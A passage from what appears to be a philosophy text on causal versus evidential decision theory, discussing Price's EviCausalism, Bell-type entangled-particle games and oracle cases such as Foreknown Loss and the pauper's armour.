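while deciding to one-box is worth $1,000,000. If f is 0.01, deciding to two-box is worth $10,990. The two decisions are equally good only if the accident is certain. A causalist who prefers to try for both boxes is holding the million fixed while considering an act that they believe would keep it out of the box, and that is the mistake the student made about her exam.

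## Whether causation depends on the agent's point of view

Causalists tell an agent to work out what each act would cause and then choose. Price thinks this order is backwards. In his view, believing that an act causes an outcome just is holding the belief that should guide a deliberating agent's credence in the outcome given the act. If he is right, anyone who has good reason to take one box because of the Predictor's record also has reason to think that the choice affects what is in the box. In the versions of Newcomb's problem where the Predictor seems to have supernatural powers, one-boxing and believing in backward causation go together.

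### Credence, chance and news from the future

Price models his proposal on Lewis's account of objective chance. Lewis thought that nothing counts as chance unless knowing it should guide people's credences. Under his Principal Principle, someone who knows the chance of an outcome should have a credence in that outcome equal to the chance. If they know a coin is fair, for example, their credence in heads should be one half.

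Lewis's Principal Principle has an exception for what he called inadmissible evidence, which bears on the outcome directly rather than through its chance. A reliable time traveller or a crystal ball might provide such evidence. Suppose someone knows that a coin is fair and also that it will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses. Lewis thought it would be an "obvious blunder" for them to keep a credence of one half that the next toss will land heads.

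Price bases a game on this exception. God offers an agent a bet on a fair coin:

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|--|--|--|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

Going by the chances, heads is worth $50 and tails $25. Satan then adds that the coin really is fair, but that his crystal ball shows it landing tails on 99 per cent of the occasions when the agent bets. Using this information,

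expected return from heads = 0.01 × $100 = $1

expected return from tails = 0.99 × $50 = $49.50

Lewis's exception favours betting on tails. But now let the agent decline to bet, which pays nothing. The new option shouldn't matter, because the bet is free and can't lose money. Yet Price argues that it changes what Satan's news tells the agent. An agent who has to bet can simply adopt a credence of 0.01 in heads. An agent who may decline learns only that heads has a probability of 0.01 given that they bet. Lewis insisted on unconditional credences when calculating U, and Price takes the only one available here to be one half, which makes heads the better bet. He concludes that Lewis has three options, all of them bad:

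- Recommend heads in both games, and ignore inadmissible evidence in the game where the agent must bet.
- Recommend tails when the agent must bet and heads when the agent may decline, so that adding an option nobody wants reverses the choice.
- Recommend tails in both games, and give up the rule that U uses unconditional credences.

Lewis knew his theory had trouble with agents who think they have foreknowledge of chance events. He set such cases aside, saying he had no firm views about them. Price objects that Newcomb's problem is just as extraordinary, and that a theorist can't claim to handle it while refusing to discuss the foreknowledge cases.

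The third option is better than Price suggests, because one half isn't the only unconditional credence available. If b is the agent's credence that they will bet, their credence in heads is 0.01 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b). Tails has the higher causal utility when that credence is below one third, which requires b to be above about 0.34. Someone offered a free bet should be nearly certain that they will accept it. At b = 0.9, the credence in heads is 0.059, so betting on heads is worth $5.90 and betting on tails $47.05. CDT therefore recommends tails in both games without using conditional credences. Price could reject this calculation, because he doubts that deliberating agents have credences about their own acts. But then the trilemma depends on that doubt, which many causalists don't share.

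Price also has a version with boxes, where this answer doesn't help. The opaque box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. According to the crystal ball, the coin lands tails for 99 per cent of people who take one box and heads for 99 per cent of people who take both. EDT and CDT disagree here as they do in Newcomb's problem. Price asks why, if such evidence may override chance when people form credences, it shouldn't also override causal independence when they choose.

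### An expert on acts and outcomes

The philosopher Ned Hall does without Lewis's exception. He compares chance to an expert whom we trust completely for their skill at judging what evidence shows, rather than for how much they know. An expert like that wouldn't stick to one half after hearing from a reliable crystal ball. On Hall's view, the chance of tails given that the agent bets is 0.99, and no evidence is inadmissible. Lewis would say that the chance is still one half but that the agent should disregard it, so he and Hall would make the same bet.

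Price treats causation too as a guide to how confident a deliberating agent should be in each outcome given each act. Roughly, B depends causally on A if an ideal agent deciding whether to do A would give B a different probability on the assumption that they do A. He calls this view EviCausalism. In the version with the coin and the boxes, the ideal agent gives tails a probability of 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so the result of the toss depends causally on the choice. What a supernatural Predictor puts in the box also depends causally on the choice. CDT then recommends one-boxing, as EDT does.

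Price doesn't insist on using the word "causation" this way. Someone could keep the ordinary notion, on which the choice doesn't affect what is in the box, and treat Newcomb's problem as an exception to CDT, much as Lewis treated crystal balls as an exception to the Principal Principle. One-boxing would still be rational. Price objects only to keeping the ordinary notion and letting it guide every choice, as most causalists do. He compares these causalists to someone who hears Satan's news but keeps betting on heads because the coin is fair. Over 100 games, that person can expect to win $100, while someone who bets on tails can expect $4,950.

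Bourne and Caddick Bourne think a causalist can accept the comparison and still insist that betting on heads is rational. When tails bettors get rich, the causalist can reply, as Lewis did about Newcomb's problem, that the riches were reserved for the irrational. They admit that this position is uncomfortable. A two-boxer can point to $1,000 that the one-boxer didn't take, but someone who bets on heads can point only to a chance that the tails bettor gave up. The position is consistent, but causalists can avoid it if they have credences about their own acts. They can then bet on tails in the coin game and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

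### Smoking and the random test

Price agrees with CDT that the agent in the smoking case should smoke, and he thinks it would be idiotic to say that smoking gives people the gene. His definition might seem to imply that it does, since smokers have the gene more often. But in his view, an agent who treats their own decision to smoke as evidence of the gene has made a mistake about probability.

To separate this case from the supernatural ones, Price asks what would happen if a random device assigned people to each act. People assigned to smoke would be no more likely to have the gene than people assigned not to, so they would be better off because they would enjoy smoking. But if the Predictor could see the future, one-boxing would still be correlated with getting the million, as in the coin test for backward causation. Price lets a correlation guide choice only if it would survive random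 assignment.

This means he sides with the two-boxers more often than his reputation as a one-boxer suggests. He says that any halfway realistic Predictor would fail dismally at forecasting random choices, and that evidentialists facing such a Predictor should therefore take both boxes. Neal's statistical Predictor is plainly of this kind.

An agent who isn't using a random device still needs a reason to think as if they were. Price finds one in the idea that "deliberation crowds out prediction", a phrase he takes from Wlodek Rabinowicz, who himself rejects the idea. On this view, other people can predict what an agent will do, but an agent who is still deciding can't treat the act as something to predict from evidence, because the agent could make any such prediction false. Jenann Ismael compares this to promising. Saying "I promise" makes it true that the speaker has promised, so they don't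 need to look for evidence first. Similarly, a decision helps to make true the agent's belief about what they will do.

Price goes further, arguing that an agent who knew about an earlier fact supposedly correlated with one act could choose the other, as in the bilking argument. He concludes that a free agent can't regard their act as correlated with anything they could know before choosing. A medical test could reveal the gene, so the agent's choice gives them no evidence about it.

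This argument has two problems. First, an agent who would break a correlation if they knew the earlier fact may still have reason to rely on it while they don't know. As Ahmed points out about learning the causes of one's choice, the knowledge changes the problem. Second, an agent could find out what is in an opaque box by lifting the lid. If that counts as something they could know before choosing, the argument also removes the correlation that Price needs for one-boxing, so he needs the contents of the box to be hidden in some deeper way than the gene is. The random test separates the two cases as he wants, but it doesn't explain why someone who is choosing in the ordinary way should ignore evidence about others who chose that way.

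### An old dispute under a new name

An obvious objection is that Price has only relabelled the dispute. Causalists and evidentialists disagree about whether to take the extra $1,000, and calling the million an effect of one-boxing doesn't make it any more rational to leave the $1,000. In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton (2014) raise the objection from the evidentialist side, asking what is attractive about stating the shared content of EDT and CDT in causal terms if the two never diverge on Price's view.

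Price answers that causal beliefs are convenient. He compares them to a high-level programming language, which most programmers find easier to use than machine code. People are bad at working out what their acts are evidence for, and knowing that smoking doesn't cause the gene saves them from a mistake.

Price answers the causalist with a challenge that Lewis issued to rival theories of chance. Lewis said that philosophers could posit whatever they liked, but shouldn't call it chance unless they could show why knowing about it should affect people's credences. Price likewise asks causalists to show why causation, as they understand it, should guide choice even when it conflicts with the evidence. Lewis admitted that the debate was deadlocked, and Price takes this as a sign that Lewis had no such explanation. The causalist will give the natural explanation that people act to bring about good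 results. Price can accept this too, because he and the causalist disagree about what it is to bring something about.

Joyce also objects that an agent who accepts Price's view no longer faces a Newcomb problem, which by definition excludes influence on the prediction. Price calls this a matter of terminology. He thinks the story gives the agent conflicting information about causes. The money is already in place, which normally means a choice can't affect it. But the money is also reliably correlated with a free choice, which normally means the choice does affect it. Joyce's definition requires the agent to go by the first fact, but it can't settle whether a real agent who met such a Predictor should do so.

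Gallow's distinction between controlling beliefs and controlling facts applies here too. An agent who leans towards one box in the version with the coin can make it rational to expect tails, but has no control over how the coin lands. Price holds that agents control past events correlated with their choices, which Gallow treats as a mistake about causal structure. Price's random test suggests a reply. People find out whether a switch controls a light by flipping it at arbitrary times and watching the light. If the million appears whenever a random device picks one-boxing, the agent has the same kind of evidence of control over the million.

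But that evidence can mislead. Schmidt's dwarfs could forecast the player's coin toss as easily as the player's own choice. The correlation would then survive the random test, even though an ordinary common cause explains it. Price concedes that nobody can be sure a device is truly random, because there might always be a hidden common cause. In practice, people would revise their view once they learned about the dwarfs. This suggests that they care about what explains the correlation, not just the correlation, and Gallow's distinction depends on that explanation.

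### A game with entangled particles

Physics may offer a real case of this kind. Physicists can prepare pairs of entangled particles, whose measured properties are correlated even when the particles are far apart. In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, Cavalcanti (2009) uses these pairs to construct an analogue of Newcomb's problem, which he introduces as a game show.

Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of sealed boxes. Her friend Charlie is in Brisbane with a matching row. Each box has a red button and a green button, and pressing one releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1. Only the first press on each box has any effect. Alice and Charlie press their buttons simultaneously, with Charlie choosing at random. The host multiplies the two numbers from each pair of boxes, and then averages the products for each combination of colours. With Alice's colour first, the score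 is

F = average(red, red) + average(red, green) + average(green, red) − average(green, green)

Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can instead decline to play and take $1,000. She knows that almost everyone who plays wins.

This is surprising, because F should apparently never be much above 2. Suppose each box already contains a red and a green marble. Call the numbers on Alice's marbles a₁ (red) and a₂ (green), and those on Charlie's b₁ and b₂. Each pair of boxes then contributes

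a₁(b₁ + b₂) + a₂(b₁ − b₂)

If Charlie's two numbers are the same, the second bracket is zero. If they differ, the first is zero. The other bracket is 2 or −2, so the total is also 2 or −2. The average over many boxes therefore can't exceed 2 if the numbers are independent of which buttons people press. The host explains that the boxes somehow predicted the presses, and that the numbers on the marbles depend on the prediction.

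An evidentialist plays because players nearly always win. According to Cavalcanti, a causalist treats the numbers as fixed whatever she presses, expects a score of at most 2, and leaves with $1,000.

In the laboratory version, the buttons are choices of what to measure on each particle, and the marbles are the results. Quantum mechanics allows F to reach 2√2, or about 2.83, and real experiments regularly exceed 2. The physicist John Bell proved in 1964 that no theory can explain such results if it lets influences travel no faster than light and makes the particles' hidden properties independent of the choice of measurement. Physicists disagree about which assumption fails, and Cavalcanti argues that CDT's advice depends on the answer:

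| Explanation of the correlation | CDT's advice, according to Cavalcanti |
|--|--|
| It has no causal explanation | Decline |
| Each measurement influences the distant particle | Play |
| A common cause fixes both the choices and the results | Decline |
| The choice of measurement influences the particles' earlier state | Play |

The last row covers backward causation. If Alice's choice of button helps to determine what was in the box, she has no reason to hold the numbers fixed, and her causal probabilities agree with quantum mechanics. Suppose she has credence q in this explanation and puts the rest in a common cause, which would make her expect to lose, on Cavalcanti's reasoning. Playing then has a causal utility of about q × $1,000,000, so she should play if q is above 0.001. The threshold is almost the same for a Predictor who might see the future.

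Cavalcanti also argues that a causalist with any credence in a common cause will bet against quantum mechanics in some version of the game. He averages the expected score over the competing explanations and compares the result with the score needed to win. But the prize doesn't depend on that average. If backward causation is the right explanation, it applies to every pair of boxes, and Alice wins. His conclusion still holds if the host changes the prizes instead. At q = 0.98, a causalist values playing at about $980,000 and would prefer a guaranteed $990,000. An evidentialist who trusts quantum mechanics would play for the million.

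Ahmed and Caulton find a more serious mistake. Cavalcanti's calculation treats Charlie's presses as Alice's own acts. For Alice, his presses are part of the world, and CDT lets her use any evidence that connects them with the numbers. Suppose both of Alice's marbles match Charlie's whenever he is going to press red, and only her red one does whenever he is going to press green. Then F is 4 even though nothing has predicted Alice's choice. Her causal beliefs therefore don't imply the limit of 2, or the advice to decline that depends on it.

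### Betting on whether two readings agree

Ahmed and Caulton claim that EDT and CDT conflict on three of eight possible hypotheses about the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen experiment. Two devices each have three settings, and each displays "yes" or "no". They always agree when they are on the same setting, but only a quarter of the time when they are on different settings. In *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, Schwarz works through one of the bets. The agent puts the devices on different settings, then bets either that they will agree, which pays $2, or that they will disagree, which pays $1. By the quantum statistics, betting on agreement is worth 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 and betting on disagreement is worth 0.75 × $1 = $0.75, so an evidentialist bets on disagreement.

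Suppose that each particle carries an answer for every setting, and that the agent's choice of settings doesn't affect these answers. Both particles must carry the same three answers, or the devices would sometimes disagree on the same setting. With three settings and only two answers, at least two settings must share an answer. The agent's credences in agreement for the three pairs of settings therefore add to at least 1. If the highest of these credences is M, the lowest is at least 1 − 2M. The best bet on disagreement is then worth at most 2M dollars, the value of the best bet on agreement. So CDT always permits some bet on agreement and usually requires one, although such bets bring in only 50 cents a run on average.

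Two of the three hypotheses involve no prepared answers, only a correlation without a cause. Ahmed and Caulton reach a similar result for these two hypotheses by assuming that causally independent readings must have independent chances. Schwarz replies that Bell refuted this combination of assumptions, and that a causalist can use the chances that quantum mechanics provides. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper agree with Schwarz in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?* They think CDT should take account of every lawful dependence in nature, whether or not anyone calls it causal, and that it then recommends the same bets as EDT. Their argument is convincing where there are no prepared answers, because nothing already in place could make agreement the better bet.

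The remaining hypothesis is much closer to Newcomb's problem. On this hypothesis, the particles' measurement results are fixed from the start and are correlated with the settings the agent will choose, but the choice doesn't cause them. Koberinski and colleagues object that another theorem about quantum mechanics rules out predetermined results of this sort. It is less clear that their objection works if the results can vary with the settings the agent will choose.

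If prepared answers exist, they are hidden in the deeper way that Price needed. Cavalcanti notes that anyone who could learn the hidden state in advance could use it to send signals faster than light. The correlation also persists when something arbitrary, such as radiation from distant space, selects the settings. By Price's standard, the choice of settings therefore causes the particles' earlier state, and CDT recommends betting on disagreement for an expected 75 cents. A causalist who prefers a common cause has to suppose that it also governs the radiation. No random test could prove them wrong, but they would lose out on an average of 25 cents each time they bet on agreement.

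## Choosing when the outcome is already known

An agent with foreknowledge has news that was caused by the future result itself, whereas an agent facing a Predictor has to guess what the forecast was. Lewis wrote in 1981 that cases of foreknowledge are "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". CDT gives a firm answer to Newcomb's problem, but Lewis had none for an agent with foreknowledge.

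In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz (2009) traces the remark to a comparison between Lewis's version of CDT and an earlier one by Jordan Howard Sobel. Lewis thought the two could disagree only about an agent who claims to know how a chance process will turn out. Suppose a bet costs $60 and returns $100 if a coin lands heads. The agent knows the coin is fair but has a strong hunch, with credence 0.8, that it will land heads if they bet. Sobel weights the results by their chances, so the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − $60 = −$10 and the agent should decline it. Lewis's formula uses the agent's credence in each result given the act and the dependency hypothesis, so the bet is worth 0.8 × $100 − $60 = $20 and the agent should take it.

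### A losing bet on a fair coin

Gallow replaces the hunch with an oracle, his name for any reliable source of foreknowledge, such as a time traveller or a crystal ball. In the case he calls Foreknown Loss, someone will toss a fair coin whatever the agent does. The agent can bet $50 on heads, gaining $100 if the coin lands heads and losing the $50 if it lands tails. Before the agent decides whether to bet, the oracle announces that the coin will land tails.

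Obviously the agent shouldn't bet. But a version of CDT that weights results by their chances gives

U(betting) = 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25

and U(not betting) = $0. It recommends the bet, and would do so whatever the oracle had announced, because the coin is fair either way.

Spencer (2020), in *No Crystal Balls*, blames the assumption that heads still has a chance of one half. A crystal ball, in Ned Hall's sense, is anything in the present that carries information about parts of the future that are still undetermined. Spencer argues that crystal balls are impossible. If the oracle knows that the coin will land tails, then heads has a chance of zero, and even the chance-based calculation gives the bet a value of −$50. He wants this conclusion partly to protect CDT and partly to defend the simple principle that people's credence in an outcome should equal the present chance they expect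 it to have. A crystal ball would be a counterexample to that principle.

Even if Spencer is right about what is possible, people may believe they have foreknowledge of a chancy event. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern points out that some people trust psychics, and that decision theory normally applies to people with silly beliefs too, such as that the Earth is flat. Spencer can tell someone who trusts the oracle to stop regarding the toss as chancy. That gives the right advice about this bet, but the agent then has to accept that a coin they have every reason to think fair had no chance of landing heads on this toss.

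Gallow leaves the chance at one half and questions its role in the calculation. He borrows an observation from Sidney Morgenbesser. Suppose someone refuses a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. "If you had taken the bet, you would have won" seems certainly true, although the chance of winning was only one half. In making this judgment, we keep the result of the toss as it was, because betting wouldn't have affected it. In Gallow's version of CDT, the agent therefore holds fixed every fact that is causally independent of the choice, including chancy facts about the future. The agent is sure the coin will land tails, and it would still land tails if they bet, so betting is worth −$50.

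A weaker repair doesn't go far enough. In 1982 Rabinowicz sent Lewis a long letter, which Lewis never answered, proposing that CDT use "centered" chances, which depend partly on what happens after the choice. If an agent does in fact perform an act, the result that actually follows gets a centered chance of one. Let c be the agent's credence that they will bet. If they bet, they lose $50. If they don't, centering alone leaves the value of the bet they refused at $25. So

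U(betting) = −50c + 25(1 − c) = 25 − 75c

This is positive when c is below one third, so someone who has firmly decided against the bet would have a reason to reconsider. Gallow accepts centering but rightly finds this result unacceptable, because a person who refuses the bet knows that the coin lands tails and that taking the bet would have cost them $50.

### Choosing which coin to flip

Holding the toss fixed works because the agent has no influence over it. In Gallow's next case, Choosing the Chances, the agent influences the toss by choosing which of two coins to flip. They must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If they flip the black coin, they win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. There is no bet on the white coin. The oracle announces that the coin they flip will land tails.

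It is tempting to say that the agent should flip the white coin, because the coin is going to land tails anyway. Gallow thinks this is a mistake. The agent knows that the coin they flip will land tails, but not that it would land tails whichever coin they flipped. If they flip white, the oracle's announcement was about the white coin. It contained no information about how the black coin would have landed, so flipping black would still have been worth

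2/3 × $90 − 1/3 × $90 = $30

If they flip black, the announcement was about the black coin and they lose $90. With c as the agent's credence that they will flip black,

U(black) = −90c + 30(1 − c) = 30 − 120c

U(white) = 0

CDT recommends black if c is below one quarter and white if it is above. As in Death in Damascus, the more the agent expects to choose an option, the worse that option looks. An evidentialist flips white, because white has a news value of $0 and black has one of −$90.

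The informed onlooker in Gallow's *No Difference* would object to either choice. Flipping black loses $90 the agent could have kept, and flipping white turns down a good bet.

Nobody who hears "tails" ever makes money by flipping black, as an evidentialist will object, but the oracle's accuracy explains why. Suppose that 300 people flip each coin and would have flipped the same coin whatever they heard. About 200 of the black flippers get heads, and they hear "heads". The other 100 or so, who are going to lose, hear "tails". About 200 of the white flippers also hear "tails", and two thirds of them would have won $90 by flipping black. The losses of the black flippers who heard "tails" therefore don't show that the white flippers were wise to avoid the black coin.

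The causalist still needs some way to choose. They could compare how much worse each act does than its alternative, assuming that act is chosen, as in the rule that Gallow and Barnett proposed for the psychopath button. Someone who flips black ends up $90 worse off than if they had flipped white, while someone who flips white gives up a bet worth $30. On this rule, white is the better choice because its loss is smaller. The fatalist also favored white, but on the grounds that the black coin was bound to land tails.

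### The pauper's armour

The same fatalistic reasoning is more dangerous in a case Lewis also discussed. A prince will send a pauper into battle tomorrow. The pauper has a 10 per cent chance of surviving without armour and a 90 per cent chance with it, but armour would cost their life savings. The oracle announces that the pauper will survive. Should they buy the armour?

Gallow supposes that the pauper values life ten times as much as the savings:

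| | Survives | Dies |
|--|--|--|
| Buys armour | 10 | 0 |
| Doesn't buy armour | 11 | 1 |

Let c be the pauper's credence that they will buy. If they do buy, they survive with a value of 10, and going without would have been worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If they don't buy, they survive with a value of 11, and buying would have been worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Therefore

U(buying) = 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c

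U(not buying) = 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c

The two are equal when c is one fifth. CDT recommends buying the armour when c is higher and saving the money when c is lower. So it recommends whatever the pauper already expects to do, except that it still recommends buying when they lean only weakly against it.

Gallow thinks it is a mistake to argue that the pauper has no reason to buy armour because they will survive anyway. Dummett attributed the same argument to Londoners who ignored air-raid shelters, but the pauper, unlike the Londoners, really is guaranteed to survive. Even so, a pauper who buys the armour and lives will probably owe their life to it, while one who goes without and lives didn't need it, so each is right to think that their own choice was the better one.

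As with Death in Damascus, Gallow defends only these judgements about what each act would achieve, not the changeable advice. The rule that compares each act with its alternative gives a clearer answer here. For someone who buys the armour, buying is better than not buying by 8, while for someone who doesn't, not buying is better by only 2. The rule therefore recommends buying, contrary to the fatalist's view.

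An evidentialist agrees with the fatalist if the oracle is infallible, because survival is then certain either way and not buying armour saves money. But this advice depends on that certainty. Suppose the oracle is right 98 per cent of the time, both when the pauper will survive and when the pauper will die. After hearing "you will survive", a pauper with armour has a 99.8 per cent chance of living and a pauper without it has an 84.5 per cent chance. Buying has a news value of about 9.98 and not buying about 9.45, so an evidentialist buys. At 99 per cent accuracy the figures are 9.99 and 10.17, so an evidentialist keeps the money. Few people could be sure enough of an oracle's record to risk their lives on the difference between 98 and 99 per cent accuracy.

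### Supposing first and updating afterwards

The announcements about the flipped coin and the battle are exotic evidence, because the agent's choice influences what they foretell. Exotic evidence, unlike ordinary evidence, raises the question of whether the agent should take it into account before or after supposing that they perform an act.

Gallow illustrates the question with a case whose structure he learned from John Roberts. On Christmas Eve, there are two presents under the tree, one for the agent and one for the agent's sister. One present contains a popular toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent has a decorative sticker to put on one of the presents, which makes no difference to who opens it. The oracle announces that the present with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. If the agent wants the toy, which present should they put the sticker on?

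Before the announcement, the agent regards four possibilities as equally likely. Under standard CDT, the agent first uses the announcement to eliminate the two in which the stickered present holds coal, then supposes that they put the sticker on their own present, keeping the contents of both presents fixed. Under Hitchcock's rule, the agent first supposes that they put the sticker on their own present, then applies the announcement.

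| Possibility | At the start | Standard CDT, supposing "own present" | Hitchcock's rule, supposing "own present" |
|--|--|--|--|
| Agent has the toy, sticker on own present | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sister has the toy, sticker on own present | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agent has the toy, sticker on sister's present | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sister has the toy, sticker on sister's present | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

If the toy is worth 1 and the coal 0, standard CDT assigns a value of 1/2 to putting the sticker on either present, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one. Hitchcock's rule assigns 1 to putting it on the agent's own present and 0 to putting it on the sister's. In the second row, standard CDT's calculation includes a possibility in which the announcement would have been false, which Hitchcock's rule always excludes.

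According to Stern, Hitchcock reasons that someone who makes a choice intervenes in the world, so the evidence should apply to the world with that intervention in it. If we apply the evidence before the intervention, we treat it as news about what would happen by default if the agent made no choice.

The order makes no difference in ordinary cases. Gallow proves that supposing and updating give the same result in either order so long as the evidence doesn't concern anything that the act influences. Hitchcock therefore agrees with standard CDT about Newcomb's problem. With exotic evidence the rules can separate, and applying each of them to Gallow's cases gives the following advice:

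| Rule | Foreknown Loss | Choosing the Chances | Armour | Sticker |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| CDT using uncentered chances | Bet | Flip black | Buy | Indifferent |
| Lewis's formula, using the agent's credences | Don't bet | Flip white | Don't buy | Indifferent |
| Gallow's version of CDT | Don't bet | Depends on the agent's expectations | Depends on the agent's expectations | Indifferent |
| Hitchcock's rule | Don't bet | Flip white | Don't buy | Own present |
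| EDT, with an infallible oracle | Don't bet | Flip white | Don't buy | Own present |

Causalists can evidently get almost any advice about the armour by changing how they suppose an act. Gallow credits Adam Bales with this point, and replies that the versions that give a single answer about the armour fail in other cases. The chance-based version certainly does, since it recommends a bet the agent knows will lose. The case against Lewis's formula is less conclusive, because flipping the white coin doesn't look obviously wrong.

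Hitchcock's rule agrees with EDT on every case in the table, and Gallow thinks causalists should be suspicious of it for that reason. He treats the sticker case as a version of No Difference with prescience in place of prediction. On his view, anyone who paid to put the sticker on their own present would be paying for good news about where the toy is, without changing where it is.

Gallow supposes that the agent chooses independently of the announcement, which leaves the toy where Santa put it. One could object that the oracle has already spoken, so the agent must keep the announcement fixed when considering what would happen if the sticker went elsewhere, as we normally do with the causes of a choice. But here the choice helps cause the announcement, and the announcement may help cause the choice. The choice is then part of its own causal past, so an agent who kept all of that past fixed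 could never suppose that they choose differently.

The sticker case also counts against Glymour and Meek's proposal that EDT and CDT differ only over whether choices are interventions. Even if placing the sticker is an intervention, the sticker's position is still evidence about the toy once the oracle has spoken. The agent still has to decide whether to act on evidence about something they can't affect.

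### How foreknowledge ties a choice to things it doesn't cause

Stern describes a case in which acting on such evidence looks much worse. A pregnant woman is deciding whether to start smoking, which she would find unpleasant. An oracle has told her that her baby will be underweight, and she knows that underweight babies do better on average if their mothers smoked, because smoking is a less harmful cause of low weight than a certain genetic condition.

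The causal graph contains a collision of the kind that made fuel in the tank evidence of a flat battery:

intervention → smoking → low birthweight ← genetic condition

Smoking and the condition are independent at first. Once the woman knows that the baby will be underweight, each makes the other less likely, because either would explain the low weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of babies have the condition and are always underweight. Of the others, half are underweight if their mothers smoke and 5 per cent if they don't. The probability that an underweight baby has the condition is

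0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18 if the mother smokes

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.69 if she doesn't

Hitchcock's rule uses these figures, so it recommends that she smoke if the condition is bad enough. But smoking can't remove a genetic condition, so CDT, which holds the baby's genes fixed, gives her no reason to smoke. Stern notes that in real data, underweight babies of smokers have a lower death rate than underweight babies of non-smokers. Without an oracle, this pattern is no reason to smoke during pregnancy, because smoking makes low weight more likely.

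A simpler case comes from Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will choose one of 1,000 houses at random tonight, break down the door if necessary, and steal everything he can. A crystal ball shows the agent that their front door will be lying flat tomorrow morning. The agent could kick it down now, which would hurt a little. If they do, the probability that their house will be burgled is 1 in 1,000. If they don't, a burglary is by far the most likely explanation for the fallen door, so Hitchcock's rule recommends kicking it down. CDT doesn't, because the burglar's choice of house doesn't depend on the state of the door.

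Stern admits it is unclear whether CDT is right about the door. Making sure the door falls for a harmless reason has some appeal. But here, too, the agent would be acting to get good news about the burglar, and kicking the door wouldn't deter him.

### Smoking when the lungs will blacken

Stern's best-known case of this kind involves a future medical test in a world where smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs. Someone who would enjoy smoking hears from the oracle that a future test will find their lungs black. Stern thinks they should smoke, because their lungs will blacken no matter what they do. Smoking is also the right choice under Hitchcock's rule, because given that the lungs are black, it makes no further difference to the probability of cancer.

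Gallow thinks this advice could kill someone. He also assumes that hardly anything except smoking blackens lungs. If the agent smokes, their lungs blacken, and they may well die of cancer they would have avoided by abstaining. The agent knows that their lungs will blacken, but not that this would happen even if they didn't smoke. If they abstain, they should conclude that the oracle was probably wrong, or that they misunderstood or misremembered what it said.

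Stern doesn't make Gallow's assumption, and he wasn't asking what to do when foreknowledge reveals the choice itself. But his reason for smoking, that the lungs will blacken "no matter what you do", depends on the opposite assumption. It would be a good reason if the lungs were already black. The oracle's report could also be true if the lungs will blacken only because the agent smokes, and in that case abstaining would save them.

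Stern himself criticizes Hitchcock's rule using a second version of the case. In this version, a gene also blackens the lungs but makes its carriers less susceptible to cancer. The oracle again says that the lungs will blacken. If the agent abstains, they probably have the protective gene, so under Hitchcock's rule they now have a reason to abstain. Stern objects that abstaining doesn't give anyone the gene.

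His solution changes how the agent uses exotic evidence. When choosing, the agent should treat the blackening as the effect of an outside intervention, unconnected with smoking or the gene. Abstaining is then not evidence of the gene, and smoking makes no difference to the lungs, so the agent should smoke in both versions of the case. By the same method, the agent in Climenhaga's case should leave the door alone.

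Some invented figures make the disagreement easier to see. Let 20 per cent of people have the gene, and let everyone who smokes or has the gene get black lungs, but nobody else. Black lungs lead to cancer in 10 per cent of people with the gene and 50 per cent of people without it. The rules then assign these probabilities of cancer:

| Rule | If the agent smokes | If the agent abstains |
|--|--|--|
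| Hitchcock's rule | 42% | 10% |
| Stern's rule | 42% | 42% |
| Gallow's version of CDT, agent sure to smoke | 42% | 2% |
| Gallow's version of CDT, agent sure to abstain | 10% | 10% |

The 2 per cent in the third row comes from the fifth of smokers who have the gene, whose lungs would have blackened even if they had not smoked. The other smokers would have kept healthy lungs and avoided cancer if they had abstained. If smoking is worth 5 and cancer −100, as in the earlier smoking case, Hitchcock's rule recommends abstaining and Stern's recommends smoking. Under Gallow's version of CDT, the cancer risk from smoking exceeds the risk from abstaining by 0.4 × c, where c is the agent's credence that they will smoke, so the agent should abstain if c is above one eighth and smoke if it is below. This advice is unattractively unstable, but each piece of it rests on a correct judgement about what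 smoking would do to that agent.

Stern defends his rule with an account of choice that he finds in Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that a person's present choice must seem to them irrelevant to anything past. Stern extends the idea to anything the agent already has evidence about, including the future. He thinks the agent should ignore every possibility while deciding except that their lungs will blacken for outside reasons, though he doesn't think they should actually believe this. He acknowledges that this is a considerable drawback, since Bayesians normally require people to update on exactly what they have learned. He suggests that having to give up this requirement might be the start of a new argument against CDT.

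Gallow's causalist doesn't have to give it up. The agent updates on the oracle's report in the usual way, then asks what each act would cause. Stern tells the agent to ignore the possibilities in which smoking blackens the lungs, and those are the possibilities in which the choice matters most.

Stern's rule does have a more ordinary use. Suppose a scan shows that someone's lungs are black now, but the only available statistical model has a variable for the lungs' future condition, so the person has to enter the scan as a fact about the future. Treating that fact as an intervention gives the right answer, because a choice made today can't have caused the lungs to be black already.

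### An oracle that foretells the choice

The oracle may also announce the choice itself. In Gallow's example, an agent can take either $1 or $100, with nothing else at stake, and the oracle announces that the agent will take the $1. What should the agent do?

The agent should take the $100, because the announcement hasn't changed what they want or what each option would give them. If the oracle is right, the agent will choose irrationally, but the prediction doesn't make that choice any more rational.

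Gallow compares this with someone who has an important meeting but knows from experience that they will stay in bed. They might conclude that they have no reason to get up, since they are going to miss the meeting anyway. This reasoning is bad because their knowledge that they will miss the meeting depends entirely on their knowledge that they will stay in bed, and they would no longer have it if they got up.

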